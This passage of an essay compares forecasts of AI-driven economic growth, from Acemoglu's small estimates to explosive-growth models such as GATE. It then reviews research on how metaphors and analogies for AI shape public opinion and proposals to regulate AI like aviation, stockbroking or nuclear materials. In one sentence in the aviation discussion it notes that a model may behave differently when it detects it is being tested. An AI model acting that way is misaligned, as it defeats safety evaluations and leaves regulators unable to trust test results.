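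Roodman gives a simple example of how technology makes this loop accelerate. Labor, capital, skills, technology and output all start at 1. Over a generation, investment doubles the four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output reaches 36, a ninefold increase compared with the first generation's fourfold increase.

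Without better technology, replacing workers with machines would do little for growth. In a rich country, capital is worth roughly three years of output, people invest about a quarter of output, and perhaps 5% of capital wears out each year. If machines did all the work and those proportions held, the economy would grow by about 3% a year. It could keep growing without any new workers, but growth wouldn't become explosive unless machines became much cheaper relative to what they produce.

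MacAskill and Moorhouse think a robot could pay for itself in under six months. They imagine a $100,000 robot that does a $50,000-a-year manual job but works about five times as many hours as a person, so it would earn $225,000 a year after $25,000 in running costs. That payback time is plausible for the first robots, but once there were billions, each new one would compete with all the others and earn far less than today's wage.

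The Foundation for American Innovation objects in *The limits to explosive growth* that explosive results depend on a "knife edge". In the simplest models, growth eventually slows if doubling everything people can build yields slightly less than double the output, but output accelerates toward infinity if it yields slightly more. The objection is correct about those models, and a shortage of something nobody can build more of, such as land or sunlight, would eventually slow a real economy, though the slowdown might come late. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, collecting the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply 100 times as much energy as people now use. Energy use growing by 30% a year would take more than 17 years to reach that level.

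Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the feedback loop between AI investment and economic growth, and anyone can adjust the model online. Investment pays for chips and research, which produce computing power. That computing power determines how many of the economy's tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Those workers raise output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI.

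Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says investment in computing may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time, though Epoch AI called its findings preliminary. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the GATE model, discusses its default scenario, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. That year starts in a few weeks, and there is no sign of such growth in current figures.

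The default forecast came so early partly because the model assumes an imaginary planner who allocates all the world's investment for everyone's benefit and knows in advance how AI will develop. Real investors don't know this, and they compete with one another. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which reduces or delays investment, but AI still eventually automates every task because Epoch AI built that assumption in. GATE can therefore show what full automation might do, but it isn't evidence that this will happen. Some of its other simplifications make its forecasts too conservative, such as leaving out any benefit from AI to research outside AI itself.

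### Less than 2% in a decade

At the other extreme is Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated AI's effect over ten years by multiplying two numbers:

gain in productivity = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of work tasks are exposed to AI and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average saving of about 14% gives a gain of 0.66%, which he lowered to 0.53% because early studies of AI had looked at easy tasks. Even with extra investment, he expected GDP to rise by less than 2% over the decade. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast that estimate with forecasts of growth above 30% *a year* to show how far apart the two sides are.

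The formula is reasonable for small changes, but Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots, and AI can do far more now. Even in 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other published estimates and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. Their middle estimate, 0.68, would add about 7% over a decade. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that omission harder to justify, though few of them have yet had time to affect economic output.

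A model from Anthropic's research institute gives a much wider range. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) calculate what would happen by 2030 in three scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP grows by 15% a year. The range depends mostly on how capable AI becomes, and users of the model have to choose that assumption.

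### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones explains why growth could stay low even if AI became extremely capable. He compares the economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, slow trials limit new medicines however quickly AI discovers them.

The size of the effect depends on how easily people can substitute one kind of work for another. With the same elasticity of 0.5 as before, suppose AI does an unlimited amount of some kind of work that accounts for a share *s* of GDP. Then

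output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*)

When Amdahl's law is applied to the whole economy, the parts that AI doesn't speed up limit how much total output can rise. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive programmers would raise output by about 2%. If AI could do unlimited amounts of the work that now makes up a third of the economy, output would rise by half. Spread over ten years, this would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, which is very large by modern standards but far from explosive.

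In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti add weak links to a model based on past automation. They find that automation accelerates growth, but slowly. Output in their model is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

Under the same formula, automating 90% of the economy multiplies output by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, so twenty years of slow growth wouldn't rule out very fast growth afterward. But those tasks are probably last because they are the hardest to automate, or because people want other people to do them.

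### What separates the estimates

The table lists these estimates from the slowest recorded growth to the fastest predicted. The figure for MacAskill and Moorhouse converts a century of technological progress in ten years into an annual growth rate. At the recent pace, a century of progress raises productivity about 3.5-fold, and doing so in ten years takes growth of about 13% a year.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Main assumption |
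|---|---|---|
| Foraging era, Hanson | 0.0003% | Two early population estimates are about right |
| Farming era, Hanson | 0.08% | Most people lived near subsistence |
| World economy today | About 3% | None |
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.2 points extra | AI makes a small share of today's tasks cheaper |
| Charles Jones and Tonetti | About 0.3 points extra until 2040 | Work that AI can't do holds back the rest |
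| Aghion and Bunel | About 0.7 points extra | AI affects more tasks, with bigger savings |
| Jones and colleagues | From under 0.5 points extra to 15% in total, by 2030 | AI does anything from little to almost half of cognitive work |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | About 13% for a decade | AI matches human researchers, and thinking can largely replace experiments |
| *GATE*, default scenario | 23% in 2027 | AI will automate everything, and investors know it |
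| Roodman | Even chance of 30% or more by 2043 | The pattern of the last 12,000 years continues |
| Next mode, Hanson | More than a million-fold | The next speed-up is as large as earlier ones |

Roodman and Hanson extend past trends. Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause of another acceleration, and Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labor, but neither includes that cause in his calculations, so their figures can't be more reliable than the trends. The other estimates differ mainly in whether AI takes over some or all work. If people still do some essential work, their limited number constrains the economy, but that limit disappears if AI does everything, and growth in the models can then reinforce itself. They also differ in whether AI makes new discoveries or only does existing jobs more cheaply, and in how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories,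 energy or time.

*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* observes that most economists who study AI don't consider recursive self-improvement, while most work on explosive growth ignores the practical constraints of running an AI laboratory. Acemoglu's figure looks too low now that AI does a growing share of research, and GATE's default scenario was much too early. Even so, the remaining estimates range from less than one extra percentage point of growth to growth of 15% or more.

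Official statistics may also miss some of the change. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year, and US growth figures have been about 0.3 percentage points too low because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. Epoch AI thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. An error of 0.3 points is larger than the entire annual effect Acemoglu estimates, but far too small to hide explosive growth.

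### What forecasters expect

None of these models can predict when AI will be able to replace researchers or most other workers. Forecasts of when that will happen have to rely on judgment, and they differ widely.

AI researchers have given explosive progress a substantial chance. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer was a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of human-level AI, and 80% within thirty. The median respondent also rated the argument that AI could make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years as about equally likely to be right or wrong. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, although AI had changed greatly, so they may reflect the researchers' general outlook more than the evidence.

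In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. If MacAskill and Moorhouse's fast decade can't begin until AI reaches this level, these forecasts would put its start about twenty years from now, much later than Amodei or Hassabis expects.

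Those forecasts are less pessimistic about AI than they seem. A single occupation in which AI lags is enough to delay the milestone, so AI could transform research and most office work long before 2047. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs.

*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 39% of US adults did. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

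The employees have seen models that the public hasn't, which is a reason to take them seriously. But people who expect AI to improve quickly are also more likely to join an AI company, and many employees will become richer if they are right. So far, events have been closer to the employees' expectations on this question. Anthropic polled both groups in August, and by the end of November Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't make the employees good judges of economic growth, because even a major mathematical proof may add nothing to GDP.

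## What metaphors do to opinion and policy, and whose interests they serve

Forecasts of AI's effects differ so much that few people can judge them on the numbers, and many may go by whichever comparison sounds right. Psychologists have usually found that comparisons change people's minds only slightly, though most of their studies used subjects other than AI. A comparison can matter much more when lawmakers use it to decide who should regulate a technology.

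### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both. Asked what the city should do, 74% of the students who had read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties. Of those who had read about a virus, 56% proposed enforcement and the rest proposed reforms such as better schools.

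Lakoff and Johnson's theory predicts this result. People catch or kill a dangerous animal, but they look for the source of an infection and try to stop it spreading. Hardly any of the students noticed the influence. Only 3% named the metaphor as the part of the report that had affected them most, and the great majority named the statistics.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four smaller online experiments to find out how the effect worked. In the last two, readers chose which part of the problem to investigate, so the figures for those two experiments show how many chose the police or the prisons.

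| Version of the experiment | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid metaphors throughout | 74% | 56% |
| One word, in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but readers first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 64% | 65% |
| One word, in the first sentence; readers choose what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word, in the last sentence; readers choose what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

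The word made a difference only when it described crime and came first, which suggests that people used it to interpret what followed. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), readers who chose from a list of policies also seemed to prefer those that fit the metaphor.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with a similar list and found no such effect. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without other phrases in the Addison report, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", because they suspected these phrases were keeping the beast or the virus in readers' minds. The first three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026. In the fourth, 53%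 of the people who read about a beast put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% for a virus and 56% for a plain problem. In two of the experiments, people also gave their preferences before reading anything. Reading about crime made them favor enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

Unlike these experiments, the 2011 one had students think of their own solutions. A metaphor might have more influence when people have no list in front of them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that public opinion about crime had shifted since then but the metaphors still had some influence.

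A larger body of evidence suggests that the average effect is small. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants, that compared metaphorical political messages with plain ones. On average, the metaphor moved people by 0.11 standard deviations. If half the readers of a plain message supported a policy, an effect of that size would raise support to about 54%.

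Some of those experiments changed only the words, for example by calling a political dispute a battle. Their average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which would raise support from 50% to less than 52%. Others changed the idea behind the whole message, for example by covering an election as a contest of strategy. Their average effect was 0.22, which would raise support to about 59%. Part of that larger effect may have nothing to do with metaphor, since an article about campaign strategy gives readers different information from one about policies. Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. They also found larger effects in journal articles (0.13) than in dissertations, conference papers and books (0.05), possibly because researchers publish their more striking results more readily.

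Experiments may still understate the effects of the strongest metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyze political language tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do. Metaphors of alien minds and predictions of extinction or the end of human history are more extreme than "battle", so results for that metaphor may be a poor guide to their effects.

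### What people call AI when nobody suggests a word

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans for their own metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). About 4% described something like a genie, 1% a god and 0.5% a thief.

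Few people gave metaphors like those AI leaders use. The closest group, about 5%, described AI as a force that would shape the future, and one person compared it to the arrival of smartphones. Such answers were rare partly because the question asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", so someone who expects a new industrial revolution might still have answered "a calculator".

Over those 16 months, metaphors that treated AI as humanlike became 34% more common. The metaphors also became warmer, with more answers comparing AI to a friend or teacher and fewer comparing it to a computer. People described AI as slightly less competent, even though the models were improving quickly.

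People's metaphors for AI were also correlated with how much they trusted it. Age, gender, race and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, with scores for how warm, competent and humanlike they were, raised that to 21%. People who called AI a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. But someone who already distrusts AI will naturally choose a word like "thief", and Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't show whether metaphors change behavior.

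*UK Compass*, which analyzes a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults, reports that British politicians and other elites describe AI in terms of journeys, races and war, while the public talks about brains, machines, monsters and fakes. The most common elite metaphor, AI as a journey or a path forward, accounted for 2.3% of the public's descriptions.

A "transition" is also a kind of journey, so the AI companies' favorite word may mean little to most people. It has not reassured the British public: 69% were concerned about AI's future and 19% were excited. About two thirds thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. When the researchers tested policy messages, those that offered hope without saying who would do what were popular at first, but support collapsed once people had thought about them.

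### New words and new claims

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects how the public perceives it. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Each participant read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after.

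The wording made almost no difference. The evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm and whether people might lose control of AI, and was unclear on the other. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result on testing is less certain, because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after. Oddly, the articles didn't clearly change people's views on whether humans could lose control of AI.

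In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed 470 people either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The researchers found the same effect nine months later with 604 people. In that second study, people who watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory AI answers.

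These results are consistent if claims matter more than vocabulary. Hou and colleagues changed the words but kept the claims, while the companion video added the claim that a language model can be a real social partner. Brugman and colleagues found a similar difference between words and ideas. Calling AI a "creature" in passing probably has little effect, but a speech arguing that it is one may have more. None of these experiments tested the grandest framings, such as a country of geniuses or ten industrial revolutions.

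Stories about human extinction change opinion modestly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI. Headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, although critics often say that such stories distract people from them. These present harms worried people more than catastrophe did throughout. This is good evidence about voters, but it doesn't show whether debating extinction takes up time that a legislature would otherwise spend on bias.

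Warning of extinction also seems to be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children were the most mobilizing. Messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group.

Favorable claims about AI can help AI companies. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI.

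### The airplane, the stockbroker and the bomb

Analogies may be most influential when officials build institutions around them. In the early 1990s, US export law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so a programmer needed a license to send it abroad. Programmers argued in court that code was a form of speech, which the Constitution protects. The government's power to restrict the same software depended partly on which comparison judges accepted.

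The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, and warned against using them in law without thinking through what they imply. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in *Science* in 2024. One of her examples is copyright, where AI companies compare training a model on books to a person learning by reading. If judges accept that comparison, training looks like something the law has always allowed, but publishers have a much better case for payment if judges see a model as a compressed copy of its sources.

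Two of the best-known leaders in AI have based proposals for regulation on analogies. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as the model for a regulator. Independent experts would test any AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a public agency or private evaluators authorized by the government could do the testing. The government could block a system, subject to safeguards against political favoritism.

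Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the industry would pay for his version, but most board members would be independent. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

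| Comparison | Institution | Who is in charge | What copying it closely would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | FAA | A government agency | Years of testing before release, and a power to ground unsafe models |
| Stockbrokers | FINRA | A private body that the industry funds and the government supervises | One rulebook for every company, with fines and bans |
| Nuclear materials | The international authority that the United States proposed in 1946 | An international body | No company or country could do the most dangerous work on its own |

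Amodei and Hassabis use different analogies but propose rather similar tests. They differ mainly over who should have the authority, so the choice of analogy matters most there. Neither wants to copy the institution in his analogy closely. The FAA often takes five years or more to certify a new type of aircraft, and an AI model would be long out of date by then.

The comparison with aircraft depends on testers knowing what to look for. Engineers understand why planes fly, and investigators have spent a century learning from crashes. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Regulators can ground a plane, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

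The FAA's record is also a warning about Amodei's private evaluators. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Evaluators from outside companies would be more independent than Boeing's staff were, but Karpf's worry about who pays them would still apply.

FINRA has a different weakness as a model for overseeing frontier AI. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk upsetting any one of them, whereas a frontier AI body would depend on a handful of companies for both money and expertise. FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. Investors eventually recovered much of their money, but the harm from a biological attack would be irreversible.

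Amodei's essay also shows how easily an author can change analogies. In domestic policy, he wants to regulate AI like cars, airplanes or drugs, and saves the nuclear comparison for later. But on foreign policy, he already describes AI as important in the way nuclear weapons are, "but potentially even more so". Certifying AI like a passenger jet seems hard to reconcile with the view that it is already as important to war as the atomic bomb. His best defense is that the domestic rules are for today's models and the foreign policy is for the ones he expects soon.

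Comparing AI to drugs raises a similar problem. Amodei offers drug regulation as a model for regulating AI, but also complains that it is too slow for the cures AI may find. These views are consistent, because he thinks AI brings dangers that need new checks while medicine already has plenty. But then the comparison doesn't help anyone decide how strict to be. People may often choose a policy first and look for a comparison afterward.

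*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes proposals that apply the nuclear analogy to AI policy. They would give a single international body a monopoly on the most advanced work in AI. Their models are two American proposals of 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control over dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. An AI monopoly would raise the same question of when the leading country has to give up its lead.

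### Who gains from a new era

Hoes and Gilardi report a common criticism that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies by drawing attention to speculative future powers instead of present harm. Critics make a similar charge about the grand framings in general, and the companies could plausibly benefit from them.

Investors may accept years of losses if they think they are buying part of a new era rather than an ordinary software company. Warnings can have the same effect as promises, because saying a product needs its own version of the FAA implies that it is powerful. Grand language may attract staff, since a researcher with several good offers might prefer the company that says it is doing the most important work in history. Calling AI inevitable, as Amodei has, also helps to deflect blame.

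Companies can also benefit from rules through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may then use those rules against small ones. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* points out that Hassabis avoids this accusation by exempting startups and academic researchers whose models are behind the frontier. That protects most small companies, but a startup that caught up with Google would face the same tests with a much smaller legal staff.

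Hassabis also sees a commercial benefit in being subject to the rules. He told Axios that an official "frontier" label would be a "prestige kind of asset". He discussed the plan for months with the Trump administration, European officials and rival companies before the public saw it. Such talks are a normal way to get a law passed, but they give the companies an early say in the rules they will have to follow. In a *UK Compass* focus group, a clinician complained that the tech industry had written the Labour Party's position on AI.

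Supporters of the grand framings reply that the ideas are older than the companies. Good and Vinge wrote decades ago, when neither had an AI company to promote. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the companies invented these ideas to sell software, but it doesn't rule out a subtler influence. If investors give the most money to founders who make the biggest claims, the people who run the leading companies will mostly be sincere believers in a new era. Their agreement with one another is then weaker evidence that they are right.

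The other reply is that some leaders now ask for limits on themselves. This is most convincing when the limit hurts the speaker more than rivals, so Anthropic's delay in training its next model is more convincing than its support for a law that would slow everyone. Publicity about danger also has drawbacks for AI companies. Amodei notes a strong public backlash against lightly regulated AI, and hostility to the datacenters these companies need. He rejects the popular industry view that AI merely needs "better marketing" and argues that people are worried because the risks are real.

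The backlash makes it hard to believe that warnings about AI are simply advertising to the public, but a warning that frightens voters can still impress investors and generals.

### Prophets

Several writers have noticed that predictions about AI sound religious. The religion scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books about robotics and AI follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, with a corrupt present, a sudden transformation and a perfect world in which people have new bodies. Kurzweil's singularity fits this pattern closely, while Good's idea of a last invention and Amodei's story of a final test on thousands of worlds fit it more loosely.

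Amodei shares the worry. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he complained that some AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and called it dangerous to see practical goals in "essentially religious terms". In January 2026 he also criticized people who think about AI's dangers in a quasi-religious way. But he uses some of this style himself, since "loving grace" comes from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over humanity. Hassabis, who is usually more down to earth, calls the discovery that sand can think "miraculous".

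A religious tone might lead people to trust AI too much. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the small group that compared AI to a god grew over time and was among the most trusting. The tone can also make ordinary decisions about testing and taxes seem trivial. But a prediction that sounds religious can still come true. In 1750, a promise that people would one day fly, speak across oceans and wipe out smallpox would have sounded prophetic too. It is more useful to ask whether a prediction has a date and whether its author has said what would prove it wrong, and Vinge's forecast meets both tests.

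### Motive and truth

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI will begin a new era, and that the head of an AI company would predict one 95% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that prediction should raise your estimate to only about 34%. The speaker's commercial interest makes the prediction weak evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 30%. People who conclude that AI must be ordinary because its sellers call it extraordinary are wrongly treating the prediction as evidence against a new era.

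Skeptics can have interests too. The Decoder reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, agrees that today's models can't yet truly innovate, and that he has founded a startup to fix this. He gains if investors lose faith in the current approach. His stake is no more reason to think him wrong than Amodei's shares in Anthropic are to think Amodei wrong.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words, but mostly of what people believe. Suppose a company that believed its own warnings would have a 40% chance of delaying a model by six weeks, while one that didn't would have a 5% chance. If you had thought sincerity and insincerity equally likely, the delay should raise your estimate that the company is sincere to about 89%. It would be much weaker evidence that the warnings are right. Lewis Strauss was probably sincere when he promised electricity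 too cheap to meter, but he was wrong.
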